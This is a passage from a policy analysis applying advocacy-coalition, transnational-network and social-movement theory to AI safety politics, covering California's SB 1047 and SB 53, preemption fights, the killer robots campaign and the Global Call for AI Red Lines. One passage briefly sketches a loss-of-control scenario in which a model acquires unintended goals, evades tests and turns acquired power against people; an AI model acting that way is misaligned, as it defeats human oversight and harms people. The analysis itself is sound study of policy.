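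None of these is enough without a coalition that exploits the opportunity. Weible and Nohrstedt admit that researchers know little about how coalitions do this.

The framework also requires studying the coalition's opponents. Research on the AI safety field often leaves them out, but some research on the AI industry covers them. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, researchers at four universities searched news coverage of major AI events for signs of corporate influence on regulation. They used 27 established patterns of "corporate capture" and concluded that AI companies use similar techniques to tobacco, drug and oil companies. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes a "swift and aggressive narrative attack" on AI regulation. Treating the whole industry as the opposing coalition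 would be a mistake, though, because many safety researchers work for AI companies and the companies do not always agree with one another.

### AI as a nascent subsystem

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected the line-up of allies and opponents in a mature subsystem to stay fairly stable for a decade or so. In a nascent subsystem, many actors have not yet decided what they want or whom to work with, and coalitions can take up to ten years to settle.

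*A Three-Stage Model of the Maturation of Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Garic and Leifeld, 2025) describes how rival coalitions form. In the **discovery** stage, governments, experts and others who represent a broad public work together to find solutions and endorse most proposals. Groups with narrow interests, such as trade associations, stay at the edge and protect their members. In the **differentiation** stage, people know enough to compare solutions, and both groups split into smaller clusters. In the **consolidation** stage, the clusters find that they are too small to win alone, so they merge into two or more rival coalitions, each with both broad and narrow interests.

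Garic and Leifeld based the model on Britain's response to COVID-19. They coded statements in three national newspapers, 523 from March 2020 and 1,631 from that October and November, and linked organisations that agreed more often than they disagreed. In March the government and most health experts were in one large cluster. By the autumn many of the experts had formed their own cluster and considered the government's restrictions too loose. They inferred the consolidation stage from signs of polarisation, because their data end before it would have happened. They warn that a model built on one unusually urgent case may not fit others.

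AI policy fits the model loosely. In 2023 most leading developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and governments and companies described the dangers in similar terms, much as in the discovery stage. They disagreed openly once legislators proposed binding rules, as in the differentiation stage. The lobbying over a national AI law in 2026 could be the start of consolidation. But AI has had no single emergency that made everyone search for solutions at once, and arguments over privacy and discrimination had already divided many participants.

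The best evidence on the early years comes from American states. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) combines a survey of state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 with four case studies of laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022. Of the 7,355 legislators invited to take the survey, 129 from 44 states responded. Republicans were somewhat overrepresented, and nobody from California took part.

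The two parties agreed on a good deal. Overall, 65% of the legislators thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between parties. When asked to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than easy to address. They disagreed on how to regulate AI, with 67% of Democrats choosing formal government regulation but only 38% of Republicans, most of whom preferred looser oversight. They also disagreed about particular uses. In policing, for example, 51% of Democrats thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans.

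The case studies show how legislators got around such disagreements. Idaho's bill covered software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Its first version required proof that the software was free of bias, and the committee argued over whether racial bias existed. The sponsor, a Republican, dropped that requirement and asked only that the public be able to inspect how the software worked. The legislature then passed the bill unanimously. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on AI in insurance pricing set twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups against the insurance industry, and passed on a party-line vote. A year later, some of the Republicans who had voted against it supported a bill to limit the use of facial recognition by schools and the police. Six academics gave evidence for that bill.

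Jacobson and colleagues use the term **subsystem shopping** for the way people who want a policy present the issue as part of whichever existing subsystem gives them the best chance. It works for AI because the technology affects many areas without belonging to any of them. A proposal can be about schools, policing, consumer protection or technology in general.

Bipartisan AI laws became harder to pass for three reasons. AI became linked to issues on which the parties already had fixed positions, such as racial justice; developers, who had lobbied haphazardly, became better organised; and legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones. In 2019 both parties in Illinois backed a law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later some Republicans opposed an amendment requiring certain employers to report applicants' race. The paper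 suggests that the first vote may have been a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats saw the law as a first step and Republicans saw it as a way to avoid anything stricter.

This study is good evidence that AI policy was unsettled before 2023. It is weaker evidence of how legislators would react to the AI safety field's main concerns, because it covers only laws that passed, and none of them dealt with catastrophic risks.

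Research on Germany also points to a young subsystem. In *Agenda-setting in nascent policy subsystems*, Lemke, Trein and Varone (2023) compared newspapers, parliamentary debates and a government consultation between 2017 and 2019. People emphasised somewhat different issues in each setting, but the debates converged over time, a sign that a common agenda was forming. Their *Defining Artificial Intelligence as a Policy Problem* (2024) analysed 6,421 statements by politicians, interest groups, experts and officials, most of whom treated AI as a matter of technology and innovation policy. Advocates would have to change that definition before safety could become a policy area of its own.

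### Studies that apply the framework to AI

Researchers have found coalitions in the AI policy of the United States, the European Union and China. None of these researchers identifies the AI safety field as a coalition.

Müller-Perron (2025), a co-written conference paper from Maastricht University, divides American AI policy under President Biden into two coalitions: "innovation regulationists", who wanted minimal regulation, and "ethical regulationists", who wanted stricter controls. After comparing their beliefs, resources and strategies, the paper credits the innovation regulationists with keeping binding rules limited. This division is enough to explain why Congress did little, but it groups people who fear discrimination by algorithms with people who fear human extinction, since both want stricter controls.

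*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, is a more detailed study of Europe. It examined 326 position papers that organisations sent to the European Commission in 2020, before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Lake wrote rules to pick out sentences that expressed a policy belief, about 9% of the total, and used a clustering algorithm to group organisations with similar priorities. The six resulting groups were mainly concerned with technical governance, fundamental rights, innovation, industry's compliance costs, medical safety, and a mixture of governance issues. Most contained several types of organisation. For example, non-profits supplied only about 44% of the papers in the rights group.

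Lake then compared each group's priorities with the Commission's 2020 policy paper and with the final law of 2024. The technical governance group's priorities held up best. Those of the innovation and industry groups declined most, although industry had ample resources. Lake concludes that drafting law favours beliefs that officials can turn into enforceable duties. This is plausible, but any law contains more about duties and enforcement than a policy paper does, so some of the shift would have occurred whatever the groups had argued.

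The thesis acknowledges that Lake's groups are not full advocacy coalitions, because similar position papers do not show that their authors coordinated. None of its seven main dimensions of belief concerns extreme risks from advanced AI, so an organisation that feared a loss of human control would have been placed in one of the six groups according to what else it wrote.

*The Dragon's Global AI Dream*, a 2025 conference paper, used Chinese news coverage from 2013 to 2023 to trace which actors expressed similar beliefs about AI policy. Technology companies and other non-governmental groups helped shape the national AI plan of 2017, which was mainly about the domestic economy. As central and local governments became more involved, the dominant coalition's core belief changed from the view that China should use AI to upgrade its industry to the view that it should lead global AI governance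 in competition with the United States. A change of policy core belief within a few years would be surprising in a mature subsystem. News reports are also a weak guide to disagreement in China, where the state controls the press.

*Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks* (Fenner, 2026) comes closest to distinguishing the AI safety field from its neighbours, though it uses framing theory rather than the advocacy coalition framework. It compares the arguments of two organisations that were very active on the AI Act, one representing Europe's established digital rights groups and the other representing newer, US-based groups that concentrate on existential and systemic risks. Fenner expects one view of the risks to win at the expense of the other because civil society has little room to influence EU policy. If so, the two kinds of group would be rivals even when both support regulation.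 A comparison of two organisations can't show how many others fall on each side, or whether those on the same side work together.

Kalish studies the AI safety field as a whole, but as an epistemic community. To establish whether the field is an advocacy coalition, a researcher would have to measure both beliefs and coordination, for instance by coding testimony on several bills and asking witnesses whom they had worked with.

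### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, divided the people involved in AI policy more clearly than any earlier proposal. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it that February. According to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as attacks with biological weapons or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would also have had to publish a safety plan, be able to shut down the models they controlled, and hire an outside auditor every year.

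The main question of policy core belief was whether the state should make developers take precautions before anyone had been harmed. The answers sort the participants as follows:

| Belief about the state's role | Who expressed it | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| It should require precautions during development, because the most advanced models may soon make catastrophes possible | Wiener; the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton; Anthropic | For |
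| It should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave development alone | Google, Meta, OpenAI and technology industry associations | Against |
| It should avoid rules that burden open models and public research | Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford | Against |
| It should deal with demonstrable harms before hypothetical ones | Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress | Against |

Employer and party would have been poor predictors of positions on the bill. Anthropic supported it with reservations, although the company would have had to comply with it. Lofgren and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House of Representatives, criticised the bill even though a fellow Democrat had written it and a mostly Democratic legislature had passed it.

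The opponents were united only on this bill. Lofgren wanted action on discrimination, misinformation and fake sexual images, so she might support rules that Google or Meta would resist. OpenAI argued that Congress should handle threats to national security, which is compatible with wanting a similar federal law. The bill's focus on weapons probably helped OpenAI make this argument. Subsystem shopping can backfire if the chosen subsystem belongs to another level of government.

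The bill's supporters fit the definition of a coalition better. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group from the AI safety field, officially co-sponsored the bill, which is strong coordination. Anthropic, by contrast, asked for amendments and supported the bill only after the legislature had adopted some of them.

The amendments also fit the prediction that people give up secondary beliefs first. Wiener dropped a proposed new regulatory division and criminal penalties for perjury. He also replaced a demand for "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal standard of "reasonable care", but kept the duty to take precautions. Some advocates complained that the result was too weak, but they objected to the details and shared the belief behind the bill.

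Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, report that he supported the bill's safety objectives, promised to keep working with the legislature, and announced a new effort to design rules. They also found that the two sides mostly shared the goals of innovation and safety but disagreed about how likely and how imminent the harms were. Evidence can narrow such a disagreement more easily than a clash of values. The public argument had not helped to narrow it, since opponents had dismissed the bill's premises as alarmist fantasies.

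A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Wiener had also written. Influence's *October AI policy update* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. Developers of the most advanced models must meet transparency requirements and report safety incidents, and the law protects whistleblowers. It does not require annual outside audits or the ability to shut a model down.

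The framework offers two explanations for the different outcome. Newsom may have acted as a policy broker. After the veto he appointed a group of experts to advise on rules for advanced models, and Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of its leaders. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected opponents to learn from each other most readily in a prestigious forum with professional norms, and the group fits that description. The other explanation is that SB 53 required less, since Jacobson and colleagues found that disclosure rules attract support from people who would oppose anything stronger. Both explanations are probably partly right, and only interviews with the participants could show which mattered more.

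By the framework's standards, SB 53 was a considerable success for the supporters of SB 1047. They gave up several secondary demands but established in law that the state may impose safety duties on developers before a disaster. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills with similar priorities in New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, and reports that their main elements are inspiring a possible federal law. But if the earlier agreement in Illinois is any guide, support for disclosure may not carry over to stricter rules.

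### Alliances between left and right

The campaign for stricter rules now includes people who agree on little else. In October 2025 Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama, both signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Conservatives disagree among themselves about AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside Conservative Coalitions Battling AI Policy* (2026) describes several conservative coalitions competing for influence, and reports that Bannon considered the struggle over AI regulation one of the most intense facing the administration.

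In 2026 the main dispute was over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. On March 20 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace differing state rules. *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the lobbying that followed, with a "child-first" coalition on one side and accelerationists, who want faster AI development, on the other. AI safety groups also opposed preemption because it could override laws like SB 53.

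People with different deep core beliefs, such as a religious conservative and a socialist, can belong to the same coalition if they share policy core beliefs and coordinate over time. But these allies may not share a policy core belief either. They agree that governments should restrict AI companies further, but some want to protect children, others jobs or civil rights, and others the survival of humanity. These aims lead to different rules. For example, a law that requires companies to test whether their models can help someone make biological weapons would not help a teenager who has become dependent on a chatbot.

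*Bridging the Gap* (2021) describes such an alliance better. It proposes "incompletely theorized agreements" on AI policy, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. It suggests protecting public debate from manipulation by AI systems as one subject for such an agreement. People worried about present harms and people worried about the distant future could both support this without deciding whose worry matters more.

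Idaho's law on pretrial software had support of this kind. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, helped draft it because the software threatened its members' business. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) testified about an earlier case in which the state had used algorithms to make Medicaid decisions, which interested legislators who had opposed the bill. The insurers and the ACLU had little reason to keep working together after the vote.

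Some people in the AI safety field doubt that broad alliances are useful. A commenter in the forum discussion *In my experience, the vast majority of people in AI safety* considers talk of present-day harms mostly a distraction from explaining why AI systems are hard to control. They think the policies that would help are "rather radical", such as an international pause negotiated with China, and that a larger coalition would be more useful if good policies were already politically feasible. On this view, allies who join for other reasons won't support the measures that matter most.

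A draft federal bill tested the alliance. As Leicht describes it in *The Flood*, the bill offered enforceable safety rules and more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in exchange for preempting many state laws on AI development. A group that cared only about catastrophic risk had reason to consider it. Leicht thought the safety gains were real, though he could see why someone might hold out for a better deal. Prominent AI safety groups rejected the draft outright and called it a sign of industry capture.

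This could mean that the safety groups had come to share their allies' belief in the states' right to regulate, in which case a coalition was forming. They may also have refused for tactical reasons, or because the devil shift made any deal with industry look like a trick. Another explanation, drawn from the framework, is that leaders of groups that people join for a cause have less freedom to compromise than leaders of groups that defend a material interest, because their supporters expect them to keep to the cause.

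For now, the left-right alliance is best described as a temporary pact that contains a smaller coalition of people who want safety duties for the developers of the most powerful models. The alliance as a whole would look more like a coalition if its members supported one another on bills that served only some members' aims. For example, child safety groups could campaign for tests of dangerous capabilities, and AI safety groups could campaign for limits on chatbots for children.

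### What a coalition needs to win

A coalition that wants to change the core of a policy needs at least one of the four routes to open, and enough resources to use it. The AI safety field can prepare for an accident or an election but has little control over when either happens. Having a bill ready and allies in office would help after an accident. The field's opponents would be preparing too, and could blame the accident on one company's bad management.

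Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith also expected the core of a policy to survive as long as the coalition behind it stays in power in that jurisdiction, unless a higher authority imposes a change. This makes preemption especially important, because the federal government could override a law that supporters of regulation had won in California, or impose strong safety rules on states that had never wanted them.

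Evidence changes opponents' minds mainly when the conflict is moderate. The two sides ignore each other when nobody cares much, and defend their positions when they feel under attack. Opponents also learn more easily on questions with accepted data and theories. Researchers can measure whether a model helps a novice make a weapon, so both sides might come to agree on the answer. They are less likely to agree on whether future systems will escape human control. Lofgren's complaint about the "underdeveloped science" of AI safety shows how an opponent can use that uncertainty. Even when neither side changes its mind, new evidence may persuade a broker, which can be enough to change a policy for a time.

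A negotiated settlement seems unlikely soon. AI companies dislike having to follow different rules in different states, and safety groups dislike the lack of federal rules, so both have reasons to bargain. But they are not yet in a hurting stalemate, because both still have alternatives to bargaining. Safety groups can go to state legislatures, and the companies can ask Congress to preempt state laws.

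Weible and Nohrstedt report that some studies using the framework found stable coalitions while others found members defecting, and that the evidence on learning between opponents is inconsistent. They recommend studying a subsystem over ten years or more. Binding rules on advanced models became a serious issue in the United States only around 2023, so no one will be able to say until the early 2030s whether the supporters of SB 1047 were a lasting coalition.

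## Transnational advocacy networks and pressure across borders

An advocacy coalition tries to change policy in one territory. Some campaigners also need to work abroad, because their own government refuses to listen or because the problem crosses borders. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink developed the concept of the transnational advocacy network to explain how these campaigners, who usually have little money and no formal power, sometimes get governments to change their policies. AI safety groups have good reason to work across borders, since a model trained in the United States or China can do harm anywhere.

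### Networks based on values

In *Activists beyond Borders*, Keck and Sikkink (1998) define an advocacy network by its shared values, common discourse and dense exchange of information. Its members can therefore include charities, research groups, foundations, churches, trade unions, journalists, and sympathetic officials inside governments and international organisations.

Keck and Sikkink sort transnational networks by what brings their members together. Companies and banks work across borders for material gain. Networks of scientists, including Haas's epistemic communities, form around shared causal ideas. Advocacy networks form around shared values, and their members often campaign for changes that don't benefit them, such as the release of prisoners in a country they have never visited.

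Like an epistemic community, an advocacy network makes causal claims, and it may include many scientists. But its members joined for the sake of a principle, so they would have less reason than members of an epistemic community to withdraw if one of those claims proved false. By this test, the dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists look more like an epistemic community, while a public appeal signed by former presidents, actors and child safety groups looks like an advocacy network.

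Values and interests are not always easy to separate. In ‘Targeting Lethal Weapons’, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019) prefer the neutral term "issue network" because campaigners also have careers to think about and their organisations need new projects. The same is true of people who earn their living in AI safety.

### Four tactics and the boomerang

Keck and Sikkink describe four tactics, all of which AI campaigners could use:

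| Tactic | What members of the network do | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information politics | Gather facts and testimony quickly and get them to people who can use them | Brief diplomats on how an autonomous weapon selects a target |
| Symbolic politics | Use an event, image or story to explain a distant problem | Send a "friendly" robot across London's Parliament Square, as campaigners did in 2013 |
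| Leverage politics | Get a stronger actor to apply pressure through money, trade or shame | Persuade a government to admit only tested models to its market |
| Accountability politics | Hold governments and companies to their own promises | Compare AI companies' conduct with the safety commitments they made in Seoul in 2024 |

The boomerang pattern combines these tactics. It begins when a government ignores or silences some of its citizens. They send information to allies abroad, who ask their own governments or an international organisation to press the first government. One of Keck and Sikkink's main cases is Argentina, where the military regime that took power in 1976 kidnapped and killed thousands of people. The victims' relatives could not get answers from the authorities. Argentine human rights groups passed their testimony to Amnesty International and other organisations abroad, and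 the United States later cut military aid.

A boomerang therefore needs a group blocked at home, allies who believe its story, an outside power willing to act, and a target with something to lose. An international campaign without these may still be an advocacy network, but it has to get results another way.

### Which issues succeed

According to Keck and Sikkink, networks campaign most effectively against bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people and against the denial of legal equality, as under slavery or apartheid. Campaigns against bodily harm work especially well when a short, clear causal chain links the harm to whoever is responsible.

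The causal chain matters because campaigners have to persuade strangers that someone caused the harm. Activists convinced many people that the World Bank was responsible for the damage done by projects it had funded. They had less success blaming the International Monetary Fund for hunger and food riots, because the link between its loan conditions and these harms was longer and more complicated.

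An AI catastrophe fits this account badly. It has no identifiable victims yet, and if it happened, everyone might be a victim. In the loss-of-control story, a company trains a more capable model, the model acquires goals that nobody intended, tests fail to reveal them, people give the model more power, and it uses that power against them. An opponent can dispute any of these steps. Misuse has a shorter causal chain, in which a chatbot helps a terrorist make a weapon that kills people, but the terrorist then takes most of the blame. Legal equality is at issue in AI ethics but not in either of these stories. Ethics campaigners can point to a person whom a biased system has wronged, so Keck and Sikkink would expect them to find it easier to build a network.

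AI safety campaigners can reply that AI has already hurt people. *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025), about an appeal for international limits on AI, cites "recent tragic cases of AI-driven delusion and suicide" as early glimpses of greater dangers. These cases involve a vulnerable person, bodily harm and a company that made the product, as the theory requires. They also share a cause with the feared catastrophe if both result from developers releasing systems whose behaviour they cannot reliably control.

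This is a good argument for holding developers responsible in general. It is weaker as evidence of catastrophic risk, because a chatbot that encourages a distressed user has shown no ability to escape human control. Keck and Sikkink's own work on the environment suggests how much a campaign can achieve by linking such concerns. The most effective environmental campaigns connected protecting a place with protecting the vulnerable people who lived there, and they did not have to prove that every environmental danger was equally urgent.

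Past weapons bans also show that a campaign can succeed before there are many victims. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had introduced them widely. But people already understood and feared blindness, and the causal chain from the laser to the injury was very short. AI campaigners could try to build a similar campaign around a familiar harm such as an epidemic, but they would find it harder to do so around the loss of human control, which nobody has experienced.

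### The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, is the longest-running test of these ideas in AI. It opposes weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Most AI safety groups work on other problems, but some people are involved in both. The Future of Life Institute shares the campaign's goals but is not a member. It was mainly responsible for *Slaughterbots*, a widely watched video about small armed drones, and Stuart Russell gave expert advice on the video.

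Academics were the first to warn about autonomous weapons. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) traces their warnings back more than fifteen years. In 2009 some of them formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which spent the next few years raising awareness among other experts. Politicians took little notice until Human Rights Watch adopted the issue in 2012. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched publicly in April 2013, and within months the subject had come up in two UN bodies.

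A common explanation for this sequence is **gatekeeping**. A few large organisations have most of the money, staff and access to diplomats, and smaller ones tend to work on whatever the large ones choose. In disarmament, the gatekeepers are Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Other organisations follow when these two start working on the problems caused by a weapon, and governments usually ignore the weapons that the two ignore, as happened with depleted uranium.

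Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen think this account gives the large organisations too much credit. Killer robots were a poor choice of target by the usual criteria, because the issue had no victims, no simple message and no sponsoring government, and two other weapons campaigns were already competing for attention. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen attribute the choice largely to a small group of professional campaigners who had worked on earlier weapons, moved often between organisations, and wanted a new issue that suited their skills. On either account, besides their expertise, the roboticists needed allies who knew how to run a campaign at the UN, which Haas's theory of expert influence does not require.

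Keck and Sikkink measure a network's influence in stages: putting an issue on the agenda, then changing what governments say, official procedures, policy, and finally behaviour. The campaign has done well on the early stages. Rosert and Sauer report that governments almost unanimously credit civil society with bringing autonomous weapons into UN arms control talks. Most governments came to say that people should keep meaningful control over weapons, an idea that the campaigning organisation Article 36 had introduced. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons, held informal meetings from 2014 and set up a formal expert group, which first met in 2017.

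The campaign has not led to binding rules. In November 2026, thirteen years after its launch, the treaty's 128 parties met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating them. A group of 50 states led by Ireland had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, by Stop Killer Robots' count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

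The parties make decisions by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats. Some supporters of a treaty softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, explains that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument of uncertain legal status, and a group of experts will report back in 2028.

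### Why no ban followed

Rosert and Sauer doubted in 2020 that the campaign would get a treaty, because it had copied the methods of earlier campaigns against very different weapons. Campaigners against landmines could show photographs of people who had lost limbs. Autonomous weapons have no typical appearance and cause no typical injury, because autonomy is a function that an army can add to almost any weapon. The name "killer robots" attracts attention but makes the weapons sound futuristic, which helps opponents call talks premature.

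The campaign's main legal argument, that machines could not tell civilians from soldiers, might also fail if technology improves. Rosert and Sauer preferred the ethical argument that letting a machine decide whom to kill violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They also recommended requiring human control instead of banning a type of weapon. The campaign had already begun to move towards such a requirement.

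Solovyeva and Hynek (2023) go further in *When stigmatization does not work*, arguing that the campaign caused too much alarm, which they call "over-securitization". The campaign recruited a very wide range of supporters and used imagery from science fiction to make the danger vivid. This gave the public a distorted picture of the weapons, and opponents could easily dismiss it. They suggest a quieter debate among experts, aimed at the least ambitious rule that every side could accept.

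The alarm achieved more than this advice suggests. Between 2009 and 2012 the issue mainly concerned experts, and governments paid little attention. In 2026 Russia refused even to start negotiations whose outcome was open, so an extreme demand was not the obstacle. Better framing might have won support earlier, but by 2026 most of the convention's members already supported the campaign.

The outcome fits Rosert and Sauer's criticism of the institution better than their criticism of the message. They pointed out that the convention requires consensus only by tradition, and suggested pressing for majority votes. They advised against moving the talks elsewhere because too few states supported a ban and no influential state was leading the effort the way Canada had on landmines. Both conditions have since changed. They put the necessary support at about a third of all states, and the campaign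 now counts about half. The growth from 30 supporters in 2020 overstates the change, since many non-aligned countries already wanted new law then. Ireland now leads a group that has included France, Germany and Brazil, though France and Germany took weaker positions once the conference began.

A treaty outside the convention is therefore more realistic than it was, but it might not bind the countries that matter most. China, India and Russia stayed out of the landmine talks, though the treaty still changed the behaviour of some states that never joined. Studies had shown that landmines had limited military value, whereas autonomous weapons may be far more useful. The Pentagon created an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. Campaigners say that armies have already tested or used such weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. If so, the victims that the campaign has lacked may soon be easier to identify,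 but armies will also have more reason to keep the weapons.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The nearest equivalent for advanced AI is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose signatories ask governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI systems must never do and what people must never use them for. The Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the UN in New York on September 22, 2025. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and Russell's center at Berkeley.

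More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed at the launch, and by July 2026 the totals had passed 300 and 90. The signatories include AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, and the actor Stephen Fry. State senator Scott Wiener signed, as did PauseAI, which also holds street protests for an AI treaty. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer signed as individuals. China is well represented, with signatories including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the AI company Z.ai.

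The appeal's signatories are a transnational advocacy network by Keck and Sikkink's definition, or at least the visible part of one. They come from many countries and professions, and the appeal relies more on a shared principle than on a shared theory of how AI might cause a disaster. A list of signatures cannot show how often they exchange information or whether they will keep working together.

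None of the gatekeepers from the killer robots campaign, such as Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross, has signed as an organisation, although the head of Reporters Without Borders signed personally. Under a theory that stresses gatekeepers, the gatekeepers' absence would be a serious weakness, but it may matter less in AI safety, which has its own funders, professional staff and contacts in government.

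The signatories disagree about so much that a specific demand would have been hard to write. The organisers give examples of red lines, including AI control of nuclear launches, autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, mass surveillance and the uncontrolled release of AI agents for cyberattacks. But they endorse none of them and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. This makes it easy for a former president and an AI executive to sign the same text, but without a precise proposal it is hard to accuse a government of refusing.

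The appeal also addresses "governments" in general rather than a target state, though the United States and China have the most influence over advanced AI. It lacks the other parts of a boomerang too. No group blocked at home asks for help against its own government, and the appeal does not ask any outside government to press Washington or Beijing. The Chinese signatories are mostly research institutes and academics, who are unlikely to shame their government in public.

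The appeal could still lead to a boomerang pattern. For example, American groups that could not get a law through Congress might persuade several European governments to raise the matter with the US government. To show that this had happened, a researcher would have to trace the groups' request through the European governments to a US response.

The US-based groups that lobbied on the EU's AI Act used a simpler strategy than the boomerang. They tried to influence a law that applies directly to American companies selling in Europe, so they did not need Europe to change American policy. This strategy relies on the size of the European market, and it can work even when the target government is too powerful to be swayed by boomerang pressure.

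So far the appeal relies mainly on accountability politics, which means reminding governments of what they have already accepted. Its organisers cite AI companies' commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, an understanding between the United States and China that people should control nuclear launches, and UNESCO members' rejection of AI for mass surveillance. This approach is a sensible start, but it works less well for new dangers, such as AI systems that escape control, because governments have promised little about them.

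### How the theory has aged

Keck and Sikkink wrote before social media, mostly about human rights and environmental groups. *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy* (Hall, Reiners and colleagues, 2025) reviews how such campaigns have changed since then. Law firms, consultancies and online campaign organisations now take part alongside charities. Many campaigners have also learned to influence international rules directly through experts on UN bodies, often using informal personal contacts. This looks much like the way AI safety researchers work with government institutes and scientific panels. Such informal influence is harder to measure because it leaves fewer traces.

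Opponents of liberal causes have copied these methods. CitizenGo, a conservative online campaign group, has 18 million members and works in more than a dozen languages. AI safety groups can therefore expect rival networks, some of them just as sincere, that present strict rules on AI as a threat to free speech, national strength or poor countries' development.

The boomerang strategy has become harder to use. Hall and colleagues report that 130 countries restrict non-governmental organisations' access to foreign funding, and many governments use digital surveillance against activists. A government may treat a local group as a foreign agent if the group takes money from American philanthropists to campaign on AI. Members of advocacy networks also disagree over who sets the agenda, which is likely to be a problem for AI safety because the field is so geographically concentrated.

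The success of a campaign has also become harder to judge. In *The Information Paradox*, Sikkink (2018) argues that effective issue creation can make advocacy look ineffective. In 2010, few people would have called the lack of a treaty on autonomous weapons a failure, because few had considered one. The campaign for a treaty gave governments a standard, and observers now judge the campaign by how far governments fall short of that standard.

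### Conditions for influence

Besides a suitable issue, Keck and Sikkink look for a dense network and a vulnerable target. The network needs many members in close contact, and their information has to be reliable, since one exposed exaggeration can damage them all. The target has to depend on something outsiders can withhold, or care about its reputation among the countries it wants to be grouped with.

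For AI, the hardest of these conditions to meet is a target that is vulnerable to pressure. In the classic boomerang, a powerful country such as the United States puts pressure on a weaker one. But the governments that most need persuading about advanced AI are those of the United States and China, and few outsiders can threaten either with a serious loss. Companies are easier targets because they need customers, skilled employees and access to foreign markets. Medium-sized states are also easier targets, as the growing support for a treaty on autonomous weapons suggests.

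Campaigns on advanced AI are therefore likely to affect what governments discuss and how they describe the risks well before they affect what the leading powers do. They will probably have most success where campaigners can show who was hurt and who was responsible, as with chatbots that harm children. A binding limit on the power of future systems is the least likely result, unless an accident causes harm to identifiable victims or the two leading powers come to want a limit for their own reasons.

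## Social movements, protest and collective identity

Transnational advocacy networks rely heavily on professionals who can brief diplomats and journalists. Social movements also need people with no special access or expertise, who give their time to a cause and may never see a result. Sociologists of social movements study why such people join, what holds them together and when politicians take notice.

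### What counts as a movement

In the early 1990s the sociologist Mario Diani compared his colleagues' definitions of a social movement and combined them into one. He defined a movement as an informal network of people, groups and organisations, so it has no membership list and nobody can speak for all of it. Its participants share a collective identity, a sense of who "we" are and what sets us apart from others. They are also in conflict with an opponent over a political or cultural question, usually because their demands would harm the opponent's interests.

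This definition does not depend on protest marches, so an organisation that only writes to members of parliament can belong to a movement, and people who attend a single march may not. Collective identity also separates a movement from a short-lived alliance. Bail insurers and civil liberties advocates both supported Idaho's law on pretrial software, but they did not think of themselves as one group.

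### Why some movements succeed

John McCarthy and Mayer Zald, who developed **resource mobilisation** theory in the 1970s, doubted that anger explains protest. Some people are always discontented, so discontent can't explain why a movement grows in one decade and not in another. They looked at whether organisers could gather money, labour, skills and meeting places. They also distinguished adherents, who agree with a movement's goals, from constituents, who contribute something to it. AI safety has far more adherents than constituents. In many polls, most people want stricter regulation of AI, but PauseAI has only thousands of supporters and volunteers worldwide. One reason is that everyone would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, whether or not they had contributed.

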